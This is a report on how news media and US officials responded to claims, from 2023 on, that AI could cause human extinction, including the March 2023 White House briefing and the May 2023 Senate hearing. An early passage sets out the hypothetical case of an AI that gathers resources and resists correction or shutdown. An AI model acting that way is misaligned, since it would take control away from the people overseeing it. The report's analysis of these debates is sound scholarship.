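# How the news media and public officials have handled claims that AI could cause human extinction

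## The claim, the briefing room, and technology scares before 2023

Since 2023, AI researchers, company executives and campaigners have told the public that artificial intelligence could kill all humans, and some have said that it probably will. News organizations have reported these warnings, and reporters have asked officials about them, starting with a White House press secretary in March 2023 and including the president in 2026. This report calls any public statement of either kind an *extinction claim*.

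The claim that AI could cause human extinction needs a different answer from the claim that it probably will. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred can say "could" in good faith and still want governments to act, because the loss would be total. "Probably will" means better than even odds. An official who replies that experts disagree has answered only the second claim. The best-known extinction claim, a single sentence that hundreds of executives and academics signed in May 2023, is of the first kind. The signatories asked governments to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and gave no probability (text in Nerlich, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*).

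The main argument for the claim starts with the fact that several companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Engineers train such systems rather than writing their goals line by line, and they cannot yet reliably tell what a trained system will pursue in an unfamiliar situation. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown, so a capable system whose goal differed a little from what its makers intended would have reason to gather resources and resist correction. If it were also far better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering, people could fail to stop it and die because it had diverted the things they need to live. The argument does not require the system to be malicious. As the physicist Stephen Hawking put it, in a line Nerlich quotes from the British press, "The real risk with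 AI isn't malice but competence." Critics dispute every step, especially the claims that such systems are near, that their goals would drift in dangerous directions, and that people would fail to notice in time.

Extinction is narrower than *existential risk*, the term that scholars and many newspapers prefer. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which covers the annihilation of intelligent life from Earth and any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world dictatorship that nobody could overthrow would count, even if all its subjects stayed alive. A journalist who writes "extinction" where a speaker said "existential" therefore makes the claim stronger. This mistake is easy to make because the meaning of "existential" is still changing. Nerlich cites a writer in *The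 Independent* who remarked in 2022 that the word used to refer to private angst but now referred to the fate of the planet.

### How a claim gets into the news

A *frame* is the selection and emphasis in a news item that tells readers what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. Suppose a group of AI scientists and executives publishes a warning, and one editor runs the headline "AI pioneers ask governments to act on extinction risk" while another runs "Tech bosses talk of robot doom while their software takes jobs". Both headlines are accurate. The first presents the problem as a technology that may escape control and the remedy as regulation of future systems. The second presents the problem as layoffs and blames the people who signed the warning. Sociologists use "framing contest" for the struggle among journalists, professionals and others to get their preferred frame adopted.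 *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) traced such contests over AI through millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and 57 interviews with people who work in the field. One of the three main debates it identified was moral, and was mainly about whether to slow AI development down or speed it up.

*Agenda-setting* is the effect of the amount of news coverage on which issues people think are important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the idea in 1972, after asking 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the main issues of the 1968 presidential campaign. The answers closely matched the emphasis in the news those voters received, though the match alone does not prove that the coverage came first. A month of front-page stories about AI could move it up the public's list of problems under either of the two headlines.

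Lance Bennett, an American political scientist, proposed in "Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States" (1990) that reporters "index" their coverage to the range of opinion that officials voice. In his account, the news reports disagreements among officials but mostly leaves out other critics when officials agree or keep quiet. Bennett studied the *New York Times*'s coverage of American funding for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua in the 1980s. The paper carried fewer opposing views when opposition in Congress fell quiet, although polls showed that most of the public still disliked the policy.

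If the *indexing hypothesis* applies to AI, the claim should stay in opinion pages and technology columns as long as officials treat extinction as a joke. Political reporters should begin to treat it as a legitimate subject once a senator or a prime minister repeats it. Both predictions can be checked against the record. The hypothesis may fit AI only loosely, since Bennett was writing about foreign policy, where governments hold most of the information, while in technology companies hold most of it. Horváthová, drawing on the linguist Teun van Dijk, points out that powerful private institutions also choose when and where to meet journalists and what to talk about.

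### What an official can say, and where

A White House press secretary speaks for the president and, by custom, does not make policy. She may repeat positions that the president or an agency has already taken, give out facts that the staff have cleared, decline to comment, or promise to find out. She may not commit the government to a new law or to an estimate of risk that her superiors have not settled. No statute sets these limits, but a press secretary who oversteps them risks being corrected by the president the next day and eventually losing her job.

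The setting matters as much as the office. At a briefing the press secretary stands before reporters with a binder of prepared answers. She picks who speaks and can move on after one question, and she is not under oath, but the reporters need not tell her beforehand what they will ask. A congressional hearing is slower. Witnesses usually submit written testimony, members question them in timed turns, and a deliberate lie can be a crime. A shouted question is the reverse: reporters call out to the president as he walks to his helicopter, and he can pretend not to hear. If he does reply, though, he has stated the administration's position, because he can make policy on the spot. A weak answer from the briefing room is thus poor evidence of what a government believes. It may show only that nobody had written a better one down. (Communication researchers call an answer that avoids the question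 *equivocation*.)

Scholars have no agreed way to classify official answers to extinction claims. The six categories below are provisional, and each includes an invented reply to the question "Could AI kill everyone?"

| Kind of answer | What the official does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Points to a process or review under way and takes no position | "Our science office is looking at that, and I won't get ahead of it." |
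| Redefinition | Replaces extinction with another harm | "What families ask me about is whether AI will take their jobs." |
| Reassurance | Grants some risk but tells people not to worry | "There are risks, we have good people on them, and you can sleep at night." |
| Counter-risk | Names a rival danger as the greater one | "The thing to fear is China getting there first." |
| Denial | Says that the danger does not exist or will not happen | "That's a movie plot. It isn't going to happen." |
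| Endorsement | Accepts extinction as a serious possibility | "Yes, it could, and we are planning on that basis." |

Real answers often combine two or three of these types, and the type doesn't determine whether an answer is honest. An official may defer because a review really exists, or deny the claim because physics supports the denial. In two earlier scares, over machines unrelated to chatbots, institutions gave such answers for better and worse reasons.

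### Grey goo

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, introduced the phrase "grey goo" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined a machine the size of a few molecules that builds copies of itself out of whatever it touches. The machines would keep doubling in number and, if nothing stopped them, consume the living world. Few people knew of the idea until Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote about it in *Wired* in 2000 and Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller based on a related idea, in 2002. In the spring of 2003, British newspapers reported that the Prince of Wales was afraid of grey goo.

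That summer the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology, which involves making materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre. In their report, published in July 2004, the panel said it had found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. It focused mostly on the possible toxicity of very small particles that people might breathe in or absorb, and recommended that regulators treat such particles as new chemicals. The prince wrote in the same month that he had never used the phrase. Drexler and Chris Phoenix had just argued in a journal that manufacturers would not need a free-ranging replicator, although somebody might still build one on purpose.

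The Royal Society denied the extinction claim only for the foreseeable future and redefined the risk. This was a good answer because experts had examined the claim, explained why they set it aside, and named a harm that regulators could do something about. An official who redefines the risk from a podium, with no inquiry behind the answer, gives the same kind of answer without that support.

The public's response to such information is less simple than officials tend to hope. In the 2000s, polls showed that few Americans knew much about nanotechnology, and that those who said they did were more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Some commentators inferred that support would grow as people learned more, an idea known as the "familiarity hypothesis". Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues tested it in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*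 (2008). The experiment had 1,850 participants, according to his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project. Some received no information, while others received a balanced account of risks and benefits.

After reading the balanced account, participants with pro-commerce values came to see mostly benefits, while those with egalitarian or communitarian values, who were readier to blame industry for social and environmental harm, came to see mostly risks, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts press release *Nanotechnology* (2008). Kahan explained the earlier polls by saying that technology enthusiasts both like new technologies and read about them first, so familiarity and approval go together without one causing the other. His co-author John Gastil told the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, for *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology*, that he expected attitudes to split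 as they had over nuclear power and climate change if nanotechnology became more prominent. It never became prominent enough to test his forecast well. The experiment concerned ordinary risks and benefits rather than the end of the world, but it gives a reason to doubt that more coverage of AI extinction will necessarily make everyone more alarmed or everyone calmer.

### The collider that might destroy the Earth

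The second scare concerned the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring beneath the French-Swiss border where CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collides protons at very high energy. In 2008, when the collider was almost ready, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop it, Physics World reported. They feared it might produce a microscopic black hole that would grow and swallow the planet, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The suit put old fears back on the front pages, according to *Black Holes at the LHC* (2008), a post on a physics blog. The court dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction, so no judge ever ruled on the physics (Johnson, *The Black Hole Case*, 2009).

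CERN already had a written answer in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), which updated a 2003 safety study for CERN's management. The review's main argument rests on cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the Earth's atmosphere at energies up to and beyond the collider's. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least the equivalent energy have hit the Earth since it formed, while the collider's two largest detectors would together record about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions over their planned lives. The equivalent of the collider's planned experiments has therefore already taken place about a hundred thousand times on Earth alone.

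Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that cosmic rays are an imperfect comparison. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so the product flies on at great speed and might pass through the Earth. In the collider, two protons meet head-on, and the product might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, whose calculations Ellis and colleagues used, therefore turned to white dwarfs, burnt-out stars dense enough to stop a fast black hole. They identified eight with suitable mass, age and magnetic field, which should not have survived if cosmic rays could make dangerous black holes.

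Johnson, a law professor, traced how the wording of the conclusion grew stronger as it went up through CERN, although the physics had not changed. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and colleagues wrote of "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, in a review by Braun-Munzinger, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues (*SPC Report on LSAG Documents*), endorsed the work as excluding "any possibility" of danger from black holes. In a press release from CERN (2008) a few days before the first beam, the director general, Robert Aymar, called any suggestion of risk "pure fiction".

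Johnson's criticism is too harsh in places. He says Ellis and colleagues abandoned the 2003 claim that small black holes would evaporate, and that they treated the Earth's survival as sufficient proof of safety. Their paper still uses evaporation as its first argument for safety, and it discusses the problem of slow black holes and the dense stars at length. His complaint applies much better to the press release, in which CERN's chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, repeated the figure of a hundred thousand experiments but left out the caveat.

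The hardening was at least partly deliberate. Engelen had told *The New Yorker* in 2007 that CERN instructed its officials to call the probability zero rather than very small. The rule came from experience with the press. In 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned strangelets in connection with a collider at Brookhaven, on Long Island. He called the danger implausible, but a London newspaper then announced that the machine could destroy the Earth. Because any number above zero can make a headline, an institution that wants to avoid one will round down to zero, and so deny a risk it first meant to describe as very small.

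Rounding down has a cost, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg of Oxford University worked out with the collider in mind. Johnson gives their formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety study estimates only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its reasoning is correct. Suppose, for illustration, that this estimate is one in a billion, that one in a thousand arguments of this type is wrong, and that the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand when the argument is wrong. The total chance is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. The weakness of this calculation is that nobody knows P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the reasoning is wrong. A flawed safety proof does not make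 a machine dangerous, and a critic who can choose that number freely can make any scare seem credible.

There was some reason to worry about error, however. In 1999 physicists thought that foreseeable accelerators were too weak to make black holes, but by 2001 theorists had described conditions in which the new collider could make them. The reviewers at Brookhaven, including Wilczek, had first called an upper bound of one in 5,000 on the chance of disaster "a comfortable margin of error". They revised the bound to one in 50,000 and withdrew their judgement of what was acceptable after Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, objected. Johnson concluded that disaster was unlikely but that the controversy deserved a hearing. CERN's collider has run at high energy since 2010 without causing a disaster.

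Officials who doubt that AI could cause human extinction can fairly point to the collider, since that earlier extinction claim was also made confidently and failed. But CERN could cite billions of years of natural collisions as evidence of safety, and no such record exists for machines more capable than people. The collider's critics also came almost entirely from outside particle physics. Johnson found nobody within the field who said openly that the machine might be unsafe, whereas AI's critics include some of the people who build it.

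### Artificial intelligence before 2023

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, is the longest study of early AI coverage. They searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mention AI or robots. Three paid workers rated each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Coverage rose steeply from late 2009, and in the last years studied, the subject keywords most closely associated with AI articles included "doomsday" as well as "driverless vehicles".

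Fear of losing control of AI more than tripled as a share of AI articles between the 1980s and the 2010s. The increase is uncertain because it starts from a very small base. The workers marked 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. Fast and Horvitz also counted a concern as present if only one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, it produced about one false positive in five. However, they found a similar rise in posts on the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015. Losing control is also a wider category than extinction, and could include a paragraph about a computer that runs a weapons system badly.

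Nerlich searched British newspapers for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". The earliest, from 2007, was about a television series on the future. In 2012 Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, and two partners founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies. Nerlich's search covers only about 200 articles up to June 2023 and misses writers who warned of extinction in other words, but it shows that the people quoted were a handful of famous men, most of them from outside the study of AI.

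Hawking was the most famous. In May 2014, when the film *Transcendence* was released, he and three other scientists wrote in *The Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake in history". The three included Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and Wilczek, who had set off the strangelet scare fifteen years before. In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". By then Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and humanity's "biggest existential threat". These statements described possibilities or made comparisons. Neither man said that extinction was likely, and neither was an official, so on Bennett's hypothesis political reporters had little reason to follow up their warnings.

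Two years later, President Barack Obama took up the question in a conversation with *Wired*'s editor, Scott Dadich, and Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, which the magazine published in October 2016. Obama distinguished specialized AI, already used in medicine and cars, from a general AI that could outthink people. He said he had told his national security team to worry less for now about machines taking over the world and more about hostile people using software to break into systems. He joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord in case a general AI got out of hand. He also talked at length about jobs and wages.

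Under the categories above, this answer was a redefinition with a reassurance. It was better informed than most that followed, and the word "yet" left room for a change of mind. But the joke depends on people seeing the danger in time and the system letting them reach the plug, which those who make the extinction argument deny. In a report that same week, Obama's science advisers similarly advised that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy.

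By Nerlich's count, English-language articles that mention AI and existential risk became markedly more frequent from about 2017, as the technology improved. Even Rees did not endorse the strong version of the claim. In September 2022, ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, *The Sunday Telegraph* quoted him as saying that people were more likely to suffer from human stupidity than from artificial intelligence.

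## The White House briefing of 30 March 2023

By the spring of 2023 ChatGPT had brought AI into the general news, and in March its maker, OpenAI, released a stronger model called GPT-4. On 29 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in the training of such systems. The same day, *TIME* published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and thought a pause was far too little. The next afternoon a reporter quoted both to President Joe Biden's press secretary.

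### The letter and the essay

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to one quickly. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures on the first day, including Elon Musk's and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's, and noted that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause.

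The letter comes close to claiming that AI could cause human extinction, but it never uses the word "extinction", and its strongest lines are questions, such as whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Its first footnote cites work on the everyday harms of language models alongside work on existential risk, so people with very different worries could sign. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute's staff acknowledged in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that not all the signatories fully agreed with them, and that pranksters had added false names after the letter leaked early. The staff had written the letter themselves, with advice from Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher in Montreal. They told critics who feared that other countries would catch up that six months was too short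 for that. They cited as a precedent the scientists who halted some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety rules.

Yudkowsky (2023) wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* that he had not signed the letter because he thought it understated the danger. He said that many researchers, including himself, expected that the most likely result of building "a superhumanly smart AI, under anything remotely like ..." was that "literally everyone on Earth will die." He compared a war between people and such a system to the 11th century fighting the 21st. He argued that the system would not stay inside computers, because laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences. Engineers could not learn from failures as they normally do, he argued, because the first serious one would kill everyone. He wrote that making such a system safe might take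 thirty years or more.

He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and a legal limit, to be lowered over time, on the computing power anyone could use to train a system. He said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

### The exchange

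The White House transcript of 30 March shows that the briefing covered Russia's recent detention of Evan Gershkovich, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, on a charge of espionage, and an attack three days earlier that had killed three children and three adults at a school in Nashville. Late in the hour a reporter asked what he called "not a life-or-death question", about whether Biden would throw out the first pitch at a baseball game that season. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, laughed and agreed that it wasn't, then called on Peter Doocy of Fox News.

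Doocy began with the letter, telling Jean-Pierre that a thousand of "the world's smartest people" saw profound risks to society and humanity and wanted the government to regulate AI. He asked whether it would. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration had already addressed a number of these challenges in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022. She added that "a comprehensive process" was under way to give the federal government a cohesive approach to AI, and that she had nothing to announce. Her reply deferred the question and also redefined it somewhat, because the Blueprint is mostly about other harms. Fox News listed its five principles: safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. A generous reading of the first could include a runaway system, but none of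 the five mentions losing control of one.

Doocy then said that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had warned that without an indefinite pause on AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked whether Jean-Pierre would agree "that does not sound good". People in the room laughed, as did Jean-Pierre, who told him that his delivery was "quite something". "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" She replied that all she could say was that a comprehensive process was in place. She mentioned the Blueprint again and said that officials had seen the letter and understood the concerns in it. But Doocy had asked about the essay, and she did not indicate whether anyone at the White House had read it.

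Doocy then asked whether Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, although Yudkowsky had written that the danger did not depend on whether machines are conscious. Jean-Pierre went back to the process, saying that officials were "taking this very seriously" and that she did not want to get ahead of their findings. She also told Doocy that he had laid out the risks "in a very dramatic way". He asked whether anything could be more dramatic than everyone on Earth dying. She agreed that it was "pretty dramatic", to more laughter, and ended the exchange with "Thank you for the drama."

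She had used the phrase "comprehensive process" five times in three answers. The next reporter asked about Gershkovich and apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic". It would be unfair to read much into the remark, since a colleague was in a Russian jail and the reporter had to change the mood of a room that was still laughing. But nobody present objected to treating one man's detention as a more serious topic than human extinction.

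### What the paraphrase changed

Doocy quoted only the last six words of Yudkowsky's warning, accurately, and put his own condition in front of them. Yudkowsky had predicted what would happen if somebody built a superhuman AI in roughly present circumstances, whereas Doocy told the room what would happen without an indefinite pause. Doocy's version follows from Yudkowsky's only if one assumes that, without a pause, somebody will build such a system before anyone learns to make it safe.

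A little arithmetic shows how much this step can matter. Let D be the death of everyone and S the event that somebody builds a superhuman AI in roughly present circumstances. Leaving aside other ways in which AI might kill everyone,

P(D | no pause) = P(D | S) × P(S | no pause).

Suppose an official accepts Yudkowsky's prediction almost entirely and puts P(D | S) at 95 percent, but thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that anyone will build such a system before the safety problem is solved. For her, the chance that Doocy's sentence comes true is 19 percent, which is frightening but much lower than the word "will" implies.

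Yudkowsky might not have minded Doocy's paraphrase, which is close to a line near the end of the essay, "If we go ahead on this everyone will die". It summarized his opinion fairly but not his argument, because it left out the two steps that critics attack most, that such systems are near and that nobody will make them safe in time. It also turned his "most likely result" into a certainty, and his "large training runs" into AI development in general. However, Doocy did not mention the airstrikes, which a reporter trying to make the essay sound deranged would surely have used.

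### Why a speaker avoids the question

Bavelas, Black and colleagues argue in *A Situational Explanation of Discourse* that people equivocate when every direct answer would have bad consequences for them, a bind that psychologists call an avoidance-avoidance conflict. A common explanation for answers like Jean-Pierre's is instead that politicians and their staff are evasive by nature. The researchers tested their idea at the 1984 convention where Canada's Liberal Party chose a new leader. They asked delegates whether the party could win the next election under John Turner, the favourite. Turner's supporters could happily say yes, but a rival's supporter would help Turner by saying yes and disparage the party by saying no.

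In a review of the group's research, the psychologist Peter Bull reports that judges rated answers to questions with such a conflict as significantly more equivocal than answers to questions without one. The judges used four scales to rate how clear an answer was, how far it expressed the speaker's own opinion, how far it was addressed to the person who asked, and how directly it answered the question. Jean-Pierre's "we'll let that flow" does badly on clarity and directness. A "process" does badly on the opinion scale because it doesn't express anyone's opinion.

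Her remark about Doocy's delivery was a personal response to the interviewer in place of an answer, a type of response that Waddle and Bull studied in 26 interviews with British party leaders. Most of the responses they studied contained some criticism, but over a quarter were friendlier, as hers was. The remark let her respond to the most alarming sentence of the afternoon without addressing its content.

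Bull and Simon-Vandenbergen (2014), in *Equivocation and doublespeak in far right-wing discourse*, applied the theory to one television appearance by Nick Griffin, then leader of the British National Party. Griffin would disgrace himself if he sounded racist, but much of his support came from his party's stance against immigrants. Applying the theory to the question "It sounds crazy. But is it?" gives three possible answers, each with a drawback.

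If Jean-Pierre had said that the claim was not crazy, she would have told the country that the president thought American companies might end up killing everyone. Reporters would have asked at once why he was letting them continue. The man Doocy had quoted had proposed only one remedy, a worldwide shutdown backed by military force. She would also have been making policy at a press briefing.

If Jean-Pierre had called the warning crazy, she would have been dismissing a prominent researcher without evidence to support her. CERN's director could dismiss fears about his collider as fiction because physicists had written him a safety review. Jean-Pierre cited no comparable study of AI, and if her "process" had later found a serious risk, news networks would probably have replayed the clip.

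"We don't know" was probably the truest answer. It would also have led to a headline that the White House could not rule out the end of the world, and to the same follow-up question about why the companies were free to go on. *Slipperiness, Evasion, and Ambiguity* (Bull, 2008) proposes treating the whole theory as part of the broader idea of "face", the public image that people try to protect. This helps explain why the laughter mattered, since anyone who replied solemnly after it risked seeming to have missed the joke.

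### The rest of the briefing

In this kind of analysis, an analyst can find drawbacks to any answer after the event. A better test is to compare the same speaker's answers to different questions. *Equivocation and the rhetoric of modernization* (2000) did this with five television interviews that Tony Blair gave during the 1997 British election. Blair tended to equivocate when a question about his party's modernization put him in a conflict and to answer when it did not, whereas a simply evasive speaker would have dodged both kinds of question. The association was very strong (phi = 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match).

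Jean-Pierre took dozens of questions on 30 March, and several make useful comparisons.

| Subject | What reporters asked | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Policing in Washington, D.C. | Will Biden veto a bill that overturns the city's reforms? | Yes, if it reaches his desk |
| Guns | Why is he confident that he can make the case for banning assault weapons? | He must keep people safe, and "we actually know what works" |
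| School guards | Would he consider more money for them? | More needs to happen, above all a ban on assault weapons |
| Mexico | Is the government ready to use tariffs in an energy dispute? | Nothing to share |
| Nashville | Will Biden visit? | Nothing to share "at this time" |
| Baseball | Will he attend a game? | Nothing to "preview or announce" |
| Gershkovich | Does the government regard him as wrongfully held? | The State Department has a process, and "we're going to let that process move forward" |
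| Tesla | Any reaction to its plans with a Chinese battery company? | She would have to check with her team |

Whether the president had already taken a position that the press secretary could repeat predicts her answers better than controversy does. He had taken one on assault weapons and on the policing bill, but she had nothing cleared to give out on tariffs, travel or AI. She was firm on guns, though they divide Americans bitterly and one reporter told her that recent polls did not clearly support a ban. She would not say whether Biden planned to see a ball game, though the answer would have angered nobody. On this evidence her deferral on AI was ordinary, and its wording, "we'll let that flow," closely resembled her answer about Gershkovich.

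Equivocation theory explains some of what remains. The question about school guards was awkward because yes would have endorsed a Republican alternative to gun control and no would have meant refusing to protect schools, so the press secretary returned to the ban. When asked about Tesla, she said she did not know yet. She could have said the same about the essay, which was a day old, but she didn't, perhaps because a press secretary can't say she will check whether everyone is going to die.

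Jean-Pierre gave no answer on Gershkovich's status either, but she treated only the AI question as a joke, complimenting the reporter on his delivery. Doocy was partly to blame, since he phrased "Would you agree that does not sound good?" as a joke and got the laugh before she spoke. But he followed it with a serious question. Under Lance Bennett's indexing hypothesis, she and the press corps could laugh without risk because no leading official had yet treated extinction by AI as a real possibility.

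### Three reports of the same minutes

Fox News, a network generally hostile to Biden, reported that the White House had remained "largely on the sidelines" while lawmakers of both parties began to call for oversight. When its reporters sought comment after the briefing, Jean-Pierre referred them to the National Security Council, which had not replied after more than 24 hours. The article quoted Yudkowsky's sentence in full, including its condition, and so corrected the network's own correspondent without saying so. Like the correspondent, it left out the airstrikes. It mentioned Jean-Pierre's laugh but not the laughter of others in the room.

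The news site Mediaite treated the exchange as entertainment. Its headline, which begins *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling*, also refers to the "Slaughter of All Life On Earth In Robot Apocalypse". Most of the item is a transcript that starts at Doocy's second question, so it omits his first question, on regulation, and Jean-Pierre's fullest answer. The item does not name Yudkowsky or mention his essay.

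In *The Independent*, Asher (2023) opened *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* with "robots and the looming end of organised human life" and later gave a sober account of the pause letter, but he got three details wrong. He put Doocy's condition about an indefinite pause inside the quotation marks, as though Yudkowsky had written it. He had Jean-Pierre say that she had seen the letter "from the institute", which in context means Yudkowsky's institute, although a different institute wrote the letter. He also quoted her as having a "comprehensive blueprint in place", which merges her separate references to a process and to the Blueprint and makes the government sound further along than she had claimed.

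Mediaite and Asher both wrote that the briefing was on Friday, but it was on Thursday. Jean-Pierre said the Monday shooting in Nashville had happened three days earlier, and she mentioned a presidential trip the next day. She ended with "Have a great weekend", which may have caused the mistake. The wrong day is harmless, but the misplaced quotation marks misled readers, who had no way to tell that what looked like an expert's prediction was a reporter's summary.

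In a discussion of the essay titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about existential risk, one commenter compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which politicians and television hosts laugh off a comet that is about to hit the Earth. Others thought the essay had invited ridicule. One expected that people who shared the concern would now "lose credibility", and another called a plan to bomb Chinese data centres suicidal. A third sent the essay to four friends outside the field. One of them thought it made sense to slow AI down drastically, and another wanted safeguards but found the writing overwrought. Four people are too few to prove anything, but their responses suggest that people who read the full argument did not necessarily laugh.

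### Evasion or restraint

The answers were arguably evasive, because Doocy's question, "Is it crazy?", did not require a policy. Jean-Pierre could have said that serious people disagreed and that the government was seeking advice, without committing the president to anything. Instead she pointed to a document about other harms and thanked Doocy for the show. The National Security Council was silent over the following day, which suggests that the problem went beyond a press secretary caught off guard.

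The defence of her answer is that she had no position to state. The essay had been out for a day, and a spokeswoman would be doing her job badly if she improvised any estimate of the chance of human extinction. The process also had some basis in fact, since Biden met his science advisers to discuss AI five days later.

Caution explains what the press secretary left unsaid about AI. She was just as guarded about tariffs, so an outsider can infer very little from her reticence about what the administration believed. Caution does not explain her jokes, however. "We are taking this very seriously" is hard to believe from someone who is laughing, and Mediaite and *The Independent* put the laughter in their headlines.

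### Biden's answer on 4 April

When reporters raised AI again on 4 April, the tone had changed more than the substance. According to the White House transcript, Jean-Pierre cited the "comprehensive process" twice more, said she had nothing to announce about a moratorium and could not give a timeframe. One reporter pointed out that shares in AI companies had fallen that day and asked whether the companies should be concerned about the outcome of the president's meeting. A stronger answer could have moved markets. Jean-Pierre also recalled Doocy as the colleague "who was very dramatic about AI".

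Ninety minutes later, Biden spoke to the cameras before a meeting with his science advisers (Biden, 2023, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers on Science*). He joked about AI watching the reporters. He said AI could help with disease and climate change but also carried risks to society, the economy and national security, and he specifically named bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. He compared AI to social media, which he said had harmed young people's mental health without safeguards, and said companies were responsible for making their products safe before release. He asked Congress for privacy legislation. He did not mention extinction, a pause or the letter.

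As he finished, a reporter called out, "do you think AI is dangerous?" Biden answered: "It remains to be seen. It could be."

Biden's answer was close to the "we don't know" that Jean-Pierre had avoided, and it did him no visible harm. AP's *Biden says tech companies must ensure AI products are safe* (2023) opened with the first half of the answer and went straight on to his remarks about companies' responsibility. But he was asked an easier question than she was. "Dangerous" can describe a biased hiring program as well as the end of humanity, and he had just spent several minutes on harms of the first kind, so his "could be" is no evidence of what he thought about extinction. Nobody asked him which danger he meant. The next question was about the indictment of Donald Trump, and the council discussed AI in private, according to Ambrose's *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*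 (2023).

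## May to November 2023: officials begin to repeat the warning

When Biden said "It could be" in April, he did not say which danger he meant. An American senator quoted an extinction claim but took it to be about jobs. Later, by early November, the president of the European Commission and the British prime minister had each read such a claim aloud in a formal speech, and Biden's vice president had spoken of threats to "the very existence of humanity".

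### A senator quotes Sam Altman

On 16 May a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of AI companies. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, began by playing a clone of his own voice reading a text that ChatGPT had written. He then said that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" for him was that millions of workers would lose their jobs.

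Blumenthal later reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked him what his biggest nightmare was (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*, rush transcript).

Altman had been writing about extinction, not jobs. The sentence comes from a 2015 post on his blog, which goes on to say that other threats, such as an engineered virus, are more certain to happen but less likely to kill every human. In his question, Blumenthal replaced extinction with unemployment, probably in good faith, since he had just described job losses as his own nightmare.

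Altman did not correct Blumenthal. He said that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", that it would eliminate some jobs, and that better ones would follow. Montgomery and Marcus also talked about jobs, but Marcus finished by telling the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, "and he never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said his worst fears were that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and added, "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Blumenthal thanked him and called on the next senator without asking him to elaborate.

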